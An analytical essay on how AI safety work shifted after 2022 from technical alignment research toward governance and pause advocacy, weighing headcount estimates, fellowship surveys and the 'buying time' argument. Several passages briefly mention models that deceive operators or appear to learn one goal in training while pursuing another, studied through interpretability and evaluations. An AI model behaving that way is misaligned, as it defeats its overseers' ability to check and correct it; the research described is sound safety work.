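# The Shift from Technical Alignment Research to AI Governance and Pause Advocacy after 2022

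## The kinds of work, and three explanations for the shift

People who work in AI safety try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. For most of the field's short history, they mainly did scientific research on how to build very capable systems that would reliably do what their designers wanted, and few lobbied governments or spoke to the public. After 2022, work on AI policy, public persuasion and campaigns to halt AI development grew faster than the scientific research. Some of the scientists who switched said they no longer expected anyone to solve the scientific problem in time. That may explain the whole shift or only their own career changes, since politicians also became interested in AI in the same years and the supply of grants and jobs changed.

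### What the work consists of

Technical alignment research is scientific work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In a typical job, an interpretability researcher at a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind tries to find out which of a trained neural network's internal computations produce a given answer. These researchers hope to catch a system that has learned to deceive its operators, even when its answers look fine. Other researchers work on oversight, meaning ways for people to check the work of a system that is better at the task than they are.

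AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how companies and governments develop and use AI. Some of this work is research, for example tracing the supply chain for advanced chips to work out which export controls would be effective. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, did this, and Luke Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, listed the results among the most informative research to date. Muehlhauser led governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. By Muehlhauser's account, most of those grants supported people who did not share the foundation's concern with the very long-term future, so the field's boundaries were already unclear.

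Advocates take policies to the officials who could adopt them, or to the public whose opinion those officials watch, because research alone doesn't change laws. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the job of a government affairs lead, who builds relationships with congressional staff and agency officials and presses them for particular policies. One expert told 80,000 Hours that meeting fifty people in Washington was better than writing fifty pages. Government affairs work is an "insider" strategy, which works through established institutions. Advocates with an "outsider" strategy try to change the political climate around those institutions, for instance with protests.

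Pause advocates want to halt or suspend the development of more capable AI, usually by international agreement. Felix De Simone is an organising director at PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause. Organising directors recruit volunteers, build local chapters and plan protests or call-in campaigns. De Simone said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) that a pause is already popular with Americans and that the group's job is to turn that popularity into action. Many advocates ask for much less than a pause. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that several advocacy groups helped to pass, requires the largest developers to publish safety protocols and protect whistleblowers, but allows them to keep developing AI.

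### A small field that kept away from campaigning

Hilton (2023) estimates in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe at the end of 2022, about three quarters of them in technical research. Those who worked on policy mostly chose to keep a low profile.

One reason was that a public campaign needs a demand, and they did not know what to ask for. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours talking with veterans of AI governance and found very little agreement on which policies would do more good than harm, or even on whether slowing AI progress would lower or raise the risk. He also guessed that the decisive years, if they came this century, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. On that view, the best plan for a young person was to spend years earning credibility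 in a government or a leading company, avoid doing accidental harm, and be in a position to act later.

Technical researchers were in a more awkward position because their friends and employers were building the technology they feared. Scott Alexander's August 2022 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, likens this to a world in which oil companies and climate activists go to the same parties. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Safety researchers from OpenAI had started Anthropic.

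Alexander considered what would happen if the field turned on these companies. Public shaming would hurt the firms that were sensitive to it, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and firms that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would take the lead. Heavy American regulation would make the same mistake on a larger scale by favouring China. Alexander illustrated the choice with admittedly invented dates: superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. The field would also lose the well-funded safety teams and access to the newest models that the alliance gave it. Ordinary AI researchers, whom it hoped to recruit, might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

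The argument depends a good deal on those invented dates, as Alexander partly conceded. A four-year delay may not be worth letting a worse company take the lead, but a thirty-year delay might be, if alignment researchers used the time well. The case against campaigning therefore assumed that a campaign could gain only a short delay.

Four months later Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, published the fullest catalogue of the objections, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Grace wrote that people worried about extinction had for years dismissed the idea of actively slowing AI, and that there seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. Some had told Grace that delay was futile because everyone would probably just die a few years later. Others thought it absurdly ambitious to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone the public, or expected regulators to bungle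 a technology that did not exist yet. Another objection was that safety work may go best just before the dangerous systems arrive, in which case an early delay gains little. Grace suspected less respectable motives too. Some people hoped that AI would come soon enough to extend their own lives, some hated being on the side of the Luddites, and some associated the words "slow down AI" with sabotage.

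Grace's main complaint was that the same people who met enormous technical difficulties with enthusiasm treated political difficulties as a reason not to start. Alexander had encountered a similar argument from policy researchers. When they heard that a treaty with China sounded very hard, they would ask whether it was harder than alignment, and Alexander conceded the point.

It is less clear how far any of this amounted to a rule against campaigning. Grace warned that this was one person's view of a large community. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a 2023 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, an organiser of volunteer outreach projects recalled that the field's thinkers had very little faith in the wider public and sometimes actively discouraged attempts to reach it. Another participant blamed a lack of resources instead, saying that the field was tiny, that its technical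 people were mostly computer scientists with no particular talent for persuasion, and that for fifteen years voters had cared far more about the economy and health care. A third said that an early belief in a sudden leap to superhuman AI, which would leave no time for politics to matter, had perhaps played a role, though not the main one. These recollections are coloured by hindsight, but a more recent essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, makes a similar complaint about the present, saying that research earns more status than advocacy and that many organisations censor themselves.

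The two accounts imply different sources for the growth. If a taboo held people back, its collapse could free technical researchers who already wanted to campaign. If the field lacked people with political skill, most of the growth had to come from outside the field.

### Four ways the balance can change

Governance can take up a larger share of the field because technical alignment researchers move into governance or advocacy (movers), or because people enter governance or advocacy without having done technical alignment work (new entrants). De Simone, who began in environmental policy, looks like a new entrant. The share can also grow because technical researchers leave AI safety altogether, or because the same work is relabeled as governance.

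A simple headcount is a poor way to tell these cases apart. Suppose a field has 300 people in technical work and 100 in governance, and the governance share rises from 25% to 37.5%. Fifty people moving from technical work to governance would produce that rise, giving governance 150 people out of 400. So would 80 new people entering governance (180 out of 480), or about 133 technical people leaving the field (100 out of 267). Relabelling 50 technical jobs as governance would have the same effect as 50 moves, without changing anyone's work. People give up alignment research for politics only in the first case.

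Departures from technical alignment research are easy to miss because safety researchers often work at the companies that build AI. Alexander observed that the field did not distinguish sharply between making AI safer and making it more capable. Someone who joined OpenAI to work on its safety team and now improves its products has left alignment research without changing employer.

Relabelling is a particular problem for model evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do dangerous things or will misbehave. A scientist may run such a test to learn how systems fail, and a regulator may use the same result to decide what a company must fix. Transformer reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited technical staff from leading AI companies to carry out evaluations. A researcher who made that move may be running much the same experiments as before, so one count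 will record a change of field while another will not.

### Doubt, opportunity and money

Alignment pessimism is the belief that researchers are unlikely to solve technical alignment before AI becomes dangerous. It gives technical researchers a direct reason to change jobs. If the research will not finish in time, one more person working on it adds little, but a delay might give the other researchers the time they need. People in the field call working for a delay "buying time". If pessimism caused the shift, the most pessimistic technical researchers should have moved first, without waiting for politicians to take an interest. They should also favour a halt over a law that makes companies apply the best available safety methods, because they think those methods do not work.

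Adoption pessimists, by contrast, think that useful safety measures exist or will exist, but that companies will not apply them unless compelled to. They too have a reason to leave technical research, but they would naturally favour binding standards. Someone who left and says only that technical work "is not enough" could hold either view, so what that person went on to campaign for helps show which.

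Alignment pessimism does not lead to politics by itself either. Grace's essay opens with a caricature of the field's history in which people work on alignment for a decade and a half, give up, and then recoil from the idea of stopping AI because it would mean coordinating too many people. People who are pessimistic about both alignment and politics become resigned, and perhaps leave the field. Alignment pessimists become campaigners only if they also believe that a halt is at least as easy to achieve as a solution.

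The second explanation is that a policy window, a limited period in which officials are unusually ready to act on an issue, opened in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT had made AI a public concern. Time spent with legislators suddenly became more valuable, so people could have moved into policy work without changing their opinion of alignment research. If this drove the shift, moves should cluster after early 2023. They should include people who expect alignment research to succeed, since they may still want laws against misuse or careless competitors. People with political experience should also arrive from other causes, and fewer people should move once officials lose interest.

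Dates are an imperfect test of this because some people anticipated the opportunity. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, wrote in the LessWrong discussion of having done substantially less technical work in 2022 to take up outreach. Hendrycks expected language models to threaten Google's search business before long, and had noticed at a rich person's party that well-connected guests were growing anxious about AI. The change came before ChatGPT, so its date fits the doubt explanation, which predicts early moves, but the reason Hendrycks gave was opportunity.

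Money and jobs could have moved people into governance even if their beliefs had not changed and they had no special interest in politics. A graduate who would happily do either kind of work will take the job that exists. If this drove the shift, governance should have grown where grants and vacancies appeared, with some lag for hiring. A surge of unpaid protesters would count against this explanation, as does Muehlhauser's 2021 report that Open Philanthropy could not find enough good governance projects to spend its money as fast as it wished. The funder was already willing before the shift, but it lacked suitable people and agreed goals. For money to explain the later growth, funders must have widened the range of work they would pay for, or trained the people they had failed to find.

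These explanations can combine, even for one person. A researcher might lose faith in alignment in 2021, see no use in lobbying until ministers begin to return calls in 2023, and resign only when a think tank offers a salary. That person could truthfully give any of the three as the reason. The causes can also reinforce one another, since pessimistic donors may pay for campaigns and a successful campaign may help create the next political opening. People's own accounts of why they moved are therefore limited evidence, and they count for more when they fit the order in which people moved, the policies they then asked for and the source of their pay.

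## How many people moved, and how far the counts can be trusted

Nobody keeps a register of the people who work on AI safety. The best available figures come from Stephen McAleese, who counted the field in 2022 and again in September 2025 by listing organisations and estimating how many people at each worked on AI safety. The counts are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. The 2022 count was about 300 FTEs in technical work and 100 in non-technical work, which is mostly AI governance with some forecasting and similar jobs. The 2025 count was about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

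By these numbers, the non-technical share rose from 25% to 45%. The field gained 700 posts in three years, and 400 of them were non-technical. But technical posts also doubled, so new alignment researchers more than replaced any who left for politics. McAleese had expected 484 technical FTEs in 2025, based on a curve fitted to the 2022 data, but the later count was more than 600.

The counts are rough estimates. In 2022 McAleese read staff pages, asked people at some of the organisations, collected authors' names from research sites and checked LinkedIn. McAleese estimated 277 technical FTEs (95% range 99 to 558) and 86 non-technical FTEs (range 41 to 203), then rounded both up. The non-technical estimate was less reliable because the category is vaguer and McAleese had spent less time on it. One reader who went through the list organisation by organisation thought 55 was more accurate. For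 2025 McAleese found organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and made what McAleese called an intuitive guess for each figure.

### Where the field stood in 2022

The rise from 25% to 45% depends heavily on the starting point, and McAleese's 2025 data imply a different one. McAleese fitted growth curves to the newer data and got 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. Working back three years at those rates from 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs gives roughly 340 and 230 in 2022. On these estimates, governance already had about 40% of the field in 2022, and its share then rose by five points rather than twenty.

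Part of the gap arises because the 2025 list includes many organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. Thirteen of these are non-technical, and they account for 128 of the 489 non-technical FTEs in the 2025 table. That is nearly a third of the apparent growth in non-technical work, and it may reflect a more thorough search more than new hiring. McAleese also missed technical groups in 2022, so the late additions inflate growth on both sides.

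The rest of the gap comes from how McAleese estimated headcounts for earlier years. In the 2022 model, each organisation grew steadily from its founding to its current size. The simpler 2025 model gave each organisation its current size from the start. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers therefore appear in the chart from 2010, the year the company began. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, appears with 40 people from 2018, although McAleese had estimated only 10 there in 2022. A reader who remembered 2015 objected that the chart's figure of about 50 technical researchers for that year was too high, and McAleese agreed. Inflating the early years makes later growth look slower than it was, especially where existing organisations expanded.

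The 30% growth rate may also be a poor guide to the last three years. McAleese got it from a straight line, which adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls as the field gets larger and a single rate can only be an average. Another approach is to ignore the curves and add up the organisations on the 2025 list that existed by 2022, using their 2025 sizes. This gives about 400 technical and 290 non-technical FTEs, so the split between the two hardly changes.

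A fairer comparison takes the organisations that McAleese named in 2022, with the sizes estimated at the time, and adds only the organisations founded afterwards. It leaves out the 80 technical and 10 non-technical people McAleese listed as "other" in 2022, because the 2025 tables have no such row.

| Basis of comparison | Technical / non-technical, 2022 | Non-technical share, 2022 | Technical / non-technical, 2025 | Non-technical share, 2025 |
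|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's rounded totals | 300 / 100 | 25% | 600 / 500 | 45% |
| 2025 totals projected back at the fitted growth rates | 340 / 230 | 40% | 600 / 500 | 45% |
| 2025 list, with every organisation at its 2025 size from the start | 400 / 290 | 42% | 620 / 490 | 44% |
| Organisations named in 2022, plus those founded since | 197 / 76 | 28% | 470 / 360 | 43% |

The last row deserves the most weight because its 2022 figures were estimated in 2022. It suggests the share rose by about fifteen percentage points. Some of its entries are still doubtful. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, is listed as growing from 4 FTEs to 25, but a researcher there told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of those 25 worked on the risks in question. Correcting that entry lowers the 2025 share by about one percentage point.

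Hilton's estimate for the end of 2022 is based partly on McAleese's, so its support for the 25% baseline is not fully independent. It averages three sets of figures. The set adapted from McAleese had 267 technical and 81 governance FTEs. A second set, from a database called AI Watch, had 196 and 151, which would make governance 44% of the field. The third, adapted from a count by Gavin Leech that made an allowance for relevant academic work, had 580 and 100, or 15% governance. Hilton spent about two days on the estimate and described it as very uncertain. Because the starting share could be anywhere between 15% and 44%, a shift of fifteen points is a better guess than twenty, and five is possible.

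### Company researchers and other disputed cases

Readers of the 2025 count complained most about its figures for the AI companies. McAleese listed 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, a total of 85. One reader thought DeepMind's team alone had more than 40. McAleese had tried to include only teams that worked full time on safety or interpretability, and conceded that the figures might be too low because the companies had grown quickly and many of their staff worked on safety only some of the time.

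A later estimate for the companies is far higher. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people who focus on safety at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of the column, gives the number as about 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce, with about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

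Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 would raise the technical total to nearly 900 and lower the non-technical share in 2025 to 36%. That correction is probably too large. As Mentat points out, Olson left "safety" undefined, so the figure may include people who moderate abusive content or write company policy. Olson also counted half a year later than McAleese. McAleese's 2022 figures for the companies, which total 55 researchers, may have been too low as well. If so, the technical share was higher in both years, and the size of the shift might not change much.

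The other omissions are mostly on the technical side. McAleese counted 10 FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. The same researcher said that much academic safety work happens in groups that never use the label, and that the list was missing many Chinese institutes. The 80 "other" people from 2022, who included independent researchers and doctoral students, have almost no counterpart in 2025. The governance count had gaps too, since McAleese included policy staff at OpenAI and DeepMind but not at Anthropic.

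Model evaluators are harder to classify, and the two 2025 counts treated them differently. McAleese counted 50 evaluators at the UK's AI Security Institute as technical staff, along with 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests. McAleese counted another 25 people at the institute as governance staff. Jason Green-Lowe, who did a separate count of governance staff in 2025, cited Apollo's researchers as an example of people doing AI governance research in Britain. Moving the 100 evaluators McAleese counted as technical to governance would change the totals from 600 technical and 500 governance to 500 technical and 600 governance, giving governance 55% of the field.

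Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026, though one could settle some of this. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, says the organisation commissioned newer estimates from a forecaster, which remain unpublished. Todd himself guessed that thousands of people work on misalignment, not tens of thousands.

80,000 Hours' published totals vary with the definition. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives about 1,000 people for AI alignment and control. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives "a few thousand" for the most important challenges from AI, which is a wider category. Its career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes growth from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. The difference between the first two figures is not a reliable count of people in governance, because the wider category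 may well include other kinds of work, such as computer security.

### What the new governance staff do

Many of the people behind the larger governance share are government officials, not campaigners. Organisations founded after 2022 account for 195 of the non-technical FTEs in McAleese's 2025 table, and 85 of those are in three government bodies: the European AI Office (50), the UK's AI Security Institute (25) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (10). Many of these officials probably came to AI through ordinary government careers. They belong in a count of AI governance, but they are weak evidence of what alignment researchers believed.

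The nine organisations McAleese labelled as advocacy had 79 FTEs between them, about one in six of the non-technical total. PauseAI had 20 and ControlAI, another campaign group, had 10. The label applies to whole organisations, so it misses advocates at research institutes and includes researchers at campaign groups. Pause advocates would be an even smaller group, since several of the nine call for measures short of a halt.

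Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy organisation, examined the same division more closely for the United States to argue that funders should pay for more advocates. Using public websites and LinkedIn, Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time equivalent governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

The fractions come from splitting people's time. Green-Lowe counted anyone with a title such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and anyone with a title such as "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to the work of their organisations, and counted people as half-time if they seemed to spend only part of their time on AI. The count excluded government employees, full-time students, technical alignment researchers, professors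 with no tie to a policy institute or advocacy group, and people who worked on recruitment, fundraising or conferences. It included supporters of some active policy on AI even if they would never have described themselves as part of AI safety.

Green-Lowe left the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group, out of the count of researchers because the group mostly forecasts AI progress. This lowers the ratio of researchers to advocates. Leaving the ten staff of the Center for AI Policy out of the count of advocates may raise it. Green-Lowe excluded them because the organisation was running out of money and they were expected to leave the field. If all ten had been advocates, including them would have brought the ratio down to about 3.1. Green-Lowe also considered that researchers do some lobbying. Assuming they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective as professionals, the ratio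 is still almost three to one.

The list of names is not public, so outsiders cannot easily check the snap judgements behind it, although Green-Lowe offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it. The list also covers only one point in time, so it shows that paid advocates were a minority of American governance staff in 2025 but not whether their share was rising. Neither Green-Lowe nor McAleese tried to count volunteers, who matter a good deal to a protest movement.

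Google Scholar profiles give a cruder measure of the research side. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance", and by 2025 there were more than 300. Researchers choose their own tags, and a corporate compliance lawyer could use this one as easily as someone worried about extinction. The increase is good evidence that academic interest in governing AI grew several times over. Without a matching figure for technical tags, it is little help in judging the balance between governance and technical work.

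### Movers and new entrants

None of these headcounts records what people did before. McAleese's tables do show one organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (one of the oldest alignment groups), moving from the technical to the non-technical table in 2024. It had 10 FTEs in the first table and 5 in the second, where it is listed as an advocacy organisation. For everyone else, the totals give only a rough upper limit on how many people could have moved.

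If movers had filled half of the 400 new non-technical posts, 200 of the 300 people in technical work in 2022 must have left it, and the technical side must have recruited 500 others to reach 600. The backward projection makes this more plausible, since it has only 270 new posts and 340 researchers who could have moved. But movers could still have filled half the posts only if 135 researchers had left, 40% of everyone in technical work. Departures on that scale would be hard to miss, so new entrants probably account for most of the growth in governance, even if movers were unusually prominent or senior.

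This arithmetic leaves out people who trained for alignment research but went into policy before holding a technical post. They should show up among the alumni of fellowships, the months-long programmes through which many people enter the field. MATS, one of the largest, pairs fellows with experienced researchers. In early to mid 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person was working to make AI more capable.

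That leaves about 15 people doing something else, such as governance, a degree or an unrelated job. At most, then, about a fifth of the respondents had moved into governance, and the share is lower if any of the 15 were studying or had left the field. Non-response is a bigger worry, because 54% of the alumni did not reply, and those who had given up on alignment might have been less inclined to. The survey also took place only a year or so after politicians began to take an interest, too early to capture later moves.

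MATS (2026) analysed a newer survey that covers later fellows, with replies collected from 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025. It is less useful here, mainly because "AI safety organisation" could mean a laboratory or a think tank. The table puts between 83% and 100% of each recent cohort at such an organisation, while the text beside it gives 50% to more than 80%. MATS also warns that the replies lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. Future surveys would have to record which track people started in, because the programme no longer trains only technical researchers. Applicants for the summer of 2026 could choose tracks in policy and strategy or in technical governance.

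For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Chris Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had taken part in nine fellowships, some technical and some in governance. People who took a second fellowship mostly stayed on the same side, technical or governance. Clay found 13 direct links between MATS and SPAR, both technical programmes, and 13 between GovAI and ERA, which Clay grouped with the governance fellowships. There were fewer links between the two sides. Counting moves in either direction, Clay found six between MATS and ERA and four between MATS and Talos, a governance programme that concentrates on placing people in jobs. The sample included 218 people from MATS.

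Clay's data also fit the idea that governance grew by recruiting outsiders. Only 15 of the 118 GovAI fellows listed an earlier AI safety fellowship. But the data have considerable limits. Clay estimated that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni, and people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off LinkedIn. Links between fellowships also don't capture people who go straight from an alignment job to a lobbying job. About 80% of the alumni were still in AI safety, but Clay called that figure directional, and it does not separate technical work from governance. Coding each person's work before the fellowship and in each year after it could show how many moved from one to the other. Clay lists retention in the field after one, two and three years as an open question.

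Other programmes publish even less that would help count the people who moved. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a 2026 audit of 17 of them, found that only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims, and none compared its graduates with similar applicants it had turned down. BlueDot Impact, which has taught introductory courses to thousands of people, says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define the phrase. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* says that 37% of BlueDot's 2022 cohort work full time in AI safety, but does not break the figure down by type of work. LASR Labs, a technical programme, says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. A graduate who left alignment research for a policy institute would probably still be counted in all three figures.

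The programmes now train far more technical people than governance people. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's hiring needs in April 2026, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish technical research programmes that year, with a best guess in the mid-hundreds for governance programmes. Governance employers must therefore either take on technical fellows or find many of their staff elsewhere. Żurek found some evidence that they want experienced political operators as well as people who combine technical and policy knowledge. A technical fellow might have that combination, but the political operators are much more likely to be new to the field.

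## The argument that delaying AI does more good than alignment research

The best-known argument for leaving alignment research to work on delaying AI appeared in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez had until recently urged nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment, but in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, they wrote that they had changed their minds. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were working to delay dangerous AI, and recommended 40 to 60%. They also wanted 20 to 40% of the people who recruited for the field to work on delay, up from about 10%.

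Larsen and colleagues assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would probably arrive in 5 to 15 years. They also assumed that alignment was hard, since it was unlikely to happen by default and existing approaches seemed unlikely to work. Many people who believed both had concluded that the field needed more alignment researchers. Larsen and colleagues thought that many existing alignment researchers would never do much to solve the problem, and could do more good by delaying AGI to give the few who might solve it extra years.

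### Buying time for the best researchers

Larsen and colleagues guessed that the best alignment researchers could be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. A median researcher who delays AGI by a year gives everyone, including the best researchers, another year to work. Buying time also seemed to require more common skills: they thought many typical MATS fellows could write a paper that made a known danger concrete, or run a good conference, but did not expect them to come up with a new approach to alignment. They thought 6 to 12 months of trying was often enough to show whether someone had a chance of being exceptional, and that anyone who did should stay in research. That may be too confident, since they also wrote that it was extremely hard to tell who would excel among the top tenth of junior researchers.

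Very little of the work they had in mind was political. They were most excited about events that would bring alignment researchers together with the people building AI, tests that might persuade a company to hold back a dangerous model, and papers that tested theoretical worries in experiments. One such paper showed that an AI system can appear to learn one goal in training while learning another. A week later, in *Ways to buy time*, they added critiques of the alignment methods that companies relied on, support for the companies' safety teams, and shared standards, such as rules against publishing research that would help others build more capable AI. They did not propose lobbying legislators, and admitted that they had little experience thinking about interventions involving governments.

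Someone who took the advice might therefore have stayed in technical work. One of their main examples, Beth Barnes's project to test AI models for dangerous behaviour, later became METR, and McAleese counted METR's evaluators as technical staff. But the argument extends beyond the examples, because if delay is what matters, a treaty can delay AI as well as a company's decision can.

A delay just before AGI would be worth more than an equally long delay in 2022. Suppose a company is about to release a model that would lead to AGI, but a test reveals that the model is misaligned, so the company stops and warns its competitors. By then the field would have more researchers, know more about alignment, and be able to study the kind of system it has to align. It may also have AI assistants. Larsen and colleagues thought that a year of research with such assistants could be worth 5 to 10 years without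 them, provided the assistants did more for alignment than for building more capable AI.

A general slowdown, such as one caused by companies publishing less, would bring fewer of these benefits, but it would still give researchers more time to do things in sequence. That could be important if each idea builds on the last, because doubling the number of researchers would not halve the time needed.

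Mau, a LessWrong commenter, thought the phrase "buying time" hid the difference between early and late delay. Slowing AI early could even leave less time for a pause later. If the careful companies hold back now, they lose the lead that would have let them pause without a less careful rival overtaking them.

### How much delay makes the switch worthwhile

The simplest version of the argument compares two careers. Suppose the field has N equally good researchers and AGI is T years away. A researcher who stays in alignment contributes T years of work. One who leaves and delays AGI by d years gives everyone else d more years, which adds up to about N × d years of work. Leaving does more good if N × d is greater than T, or

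d > T / N.

With 300 researchers and ten years left, the break-even delay is a thirtieth of a year, or about 12 days. A commenter called Emrik set out this reasoning under Akash Wasil's copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in AI safety debate strategy. Emrik could not remember any other sentence having had such a quick and large effect as the statement that delaying AI by a year gives the whole field another year. In a later note, Emrik was substantially less optimistic about the idea but still thought it was a high priority to look into.

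Linch, another commenter, thought most people could not come close to delaying AI by twelve days with ten years' work. Linch guessed that 30,000 people were working to make AI more capable, a hundred times the number working on alignment. If one person working for delay can offset the work of one of those 30,000, AI progress slows by one part in 30,000, or about three hours over ten years. That is about a hundredth of the twelve days needed. By this estimate, only someone a hundred times better at delaying AI than at alignment research should switch.

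Emrik answered that the 30,000 make both alignment research and delaying AI harder, and therefore cancel out. Linch disagreed because the two jobs meet different resistance. If alignment researchers produced a cheap fix that was easy to install, the big AI companies would willingly use it and might even thank them. People who want to delay AI have to overcome everyone whose income or ambition depends on it, which gets harder as the industry grows. Emrik agreed these were fair points, but added that a good argument or a well-designed rule also affects more people in a larger industry.

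Linch was right that the size of the industry matters, but three hours is a fair estimate only for someone who, in effect, persuades one AI researcher to stop. A law can bind the whole industry, and a few executives can delay a leading company's next model. Most people who try for such results will gain no time, but a few may gain months. An average of 12 days is possible but hard to achieve. A hundred people working for ten years would reach that average if together they had a one in three chance of delaying AGI by a decade.

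The break-even delay also depends on who switches. If ten of the 300 researchers were each 50 times as productive as the other 290, an ordinary researcher would have to delay AI by only about 5 days to justify switching, but one of the ten would have to delay it by nearly eight months.

The argument is harder to defend when many people move at once. Raising the share who work on delay from 20% to 50% would take 90 of the 300 out of alignment research and leave 150. If all of them were equally productive, those 150 would need six extra years to do what 240 people would have done in ten. If the 90 who left had produced only a tenth of the results, the rest would need about 13 extra months. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on how unevenly talent is spread and on whether the less productive researchers are the ones who leave.

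Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that each hour a researcher spent on buying time would yield the equivalent of 1.5 to 5 hours of research. They were still revising the estimate and had not published the calculation, so readers could not check how much delay it assumed.

### Whether the attempt would backfire

The formula applies whether or not alignment is hard. Pessimism about alignment still matters, because if researchers were going to finish anyway, extra time would add little and a delay would mostly postpone the benefits of AI. But a pessimist can accept the formula and still stay in research, because delay may be unachievable, the extra time may not help, or the person may be badly suited to working on delay. Trying to delay AI could also bring AGI closer, which would make d negative.

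Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, predicted that most attempts to delay AI would make things worse. Habryka wrote that people who hear that AGI will be powerful and dangerous often become more eager to help build it, to have a say in how it is used. Public concern could also turn into a fight over who controls AI, or produce clumsy rules. Habryka thought that heavy regulation had not made nuclear power safer, and that laws requiring transparent AI might well make AI less transparent.

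Habryka was just as worried that campaigners would be tempted to exaggerate or lie to gain power, that honest people would avoid them, and that newcomers who spent their first years persuading others would find it hard to think honestly about the problem. One reader asked why the field should not sacrifice a little integrity while the world was at stake and recover it later. Habryka answered that people who see each other reasoning badly stop trusting each other, and that the field would most need its judgement once AI had thrown the world into turmoil. Habryka objected to sending thousands of people to work on buying time, but still counted it among the best candidates for what to do personally.

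In *Ways to buy time*, Larsen and colleagues agreed with many of Habryka's concerns and told readers to understand them deeply before starting. They wanted most people to choose projects that were unlikely to backfire, such as demonstrating alignment failures in existing models, and thought one or two very capable teams would be enough to organise events. This makes the proposal safer but also a smaller change, since many of the people who switched would still be running experiments on AI models.

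John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised a more practical objection in a discussion with Thomas Larsen. He said that campaigners should first work out who has to make which decisions, then talk to those people. Someone selling software to hospitals does better by finding out who buys it at each hospital than by advertising in medical magazines. Wentworth thought that spreading general concern among a company's staff might do a little good but was a poor use of time, like a programmer spending a week making a slow program 0.3% faster without finding out which part is slow.

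Larsen agreed with trying to find the decision-makers, but argued that outsiders cannot know in advance which decisions will matter. In one of Larsen's scenarios, an ordinary OpenAI employee notices during a training run that a system is rapidly becoming far more capable than people, stops the run and alerts the leadership. OpenAI then warns DeepMind, and both companies pause and use their existing AI to work on alignment before a competitor catches up. This works only if that employee already understands the danger. Wentworth accepted that Larsen's estimate of about a hundred employees at OpenAI was a good reason to talk to all of them, but doubted that anyone could make a larger organisation act sensibly as a whole. If a company rewards staff for releasing products that pass a safety test, they will build products that pass the test, even if they are vaguely worried about extinction.

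Wentworth also cited Elon Musk as an example of persuasion going badly wrong. Musk was one of the first famous people the field convinced of the danger, and he responded by helping to found OpenAI. Larsen conceded that raising the alarm could do harm as well as good, and therefore preferred to approach companies already trying to build AGI.

### Who is suited to the work

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, doubted that the people most likely to take the advice were the right ones to follow it. Kulveit thought that anyone who had worked on AI safety for a long time and discovered only in late 2022 that strategy mattered was unlikely to make a good strategist. Kulveit also thought that Larsen and colleagues had reinvented AI governance under another name without learning what people in that field already knew. In Kulveit's view, the most useful recruits would understand both the technical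 and the strategic problem, and an influx of people who understood neither could easily do harm.

Larsen and colleagues had already acknowledged that governance specialists might find some of their ideas familiar. Habryka defended them on this point, saying the subject was so confused that newcomers could contribute without reading much of the existing work. But Kulveit had found a weak step in the argument, since average alignment researchers may be more replaceable than exceptional ones but are not necessarily good at persuading executives or ministers.

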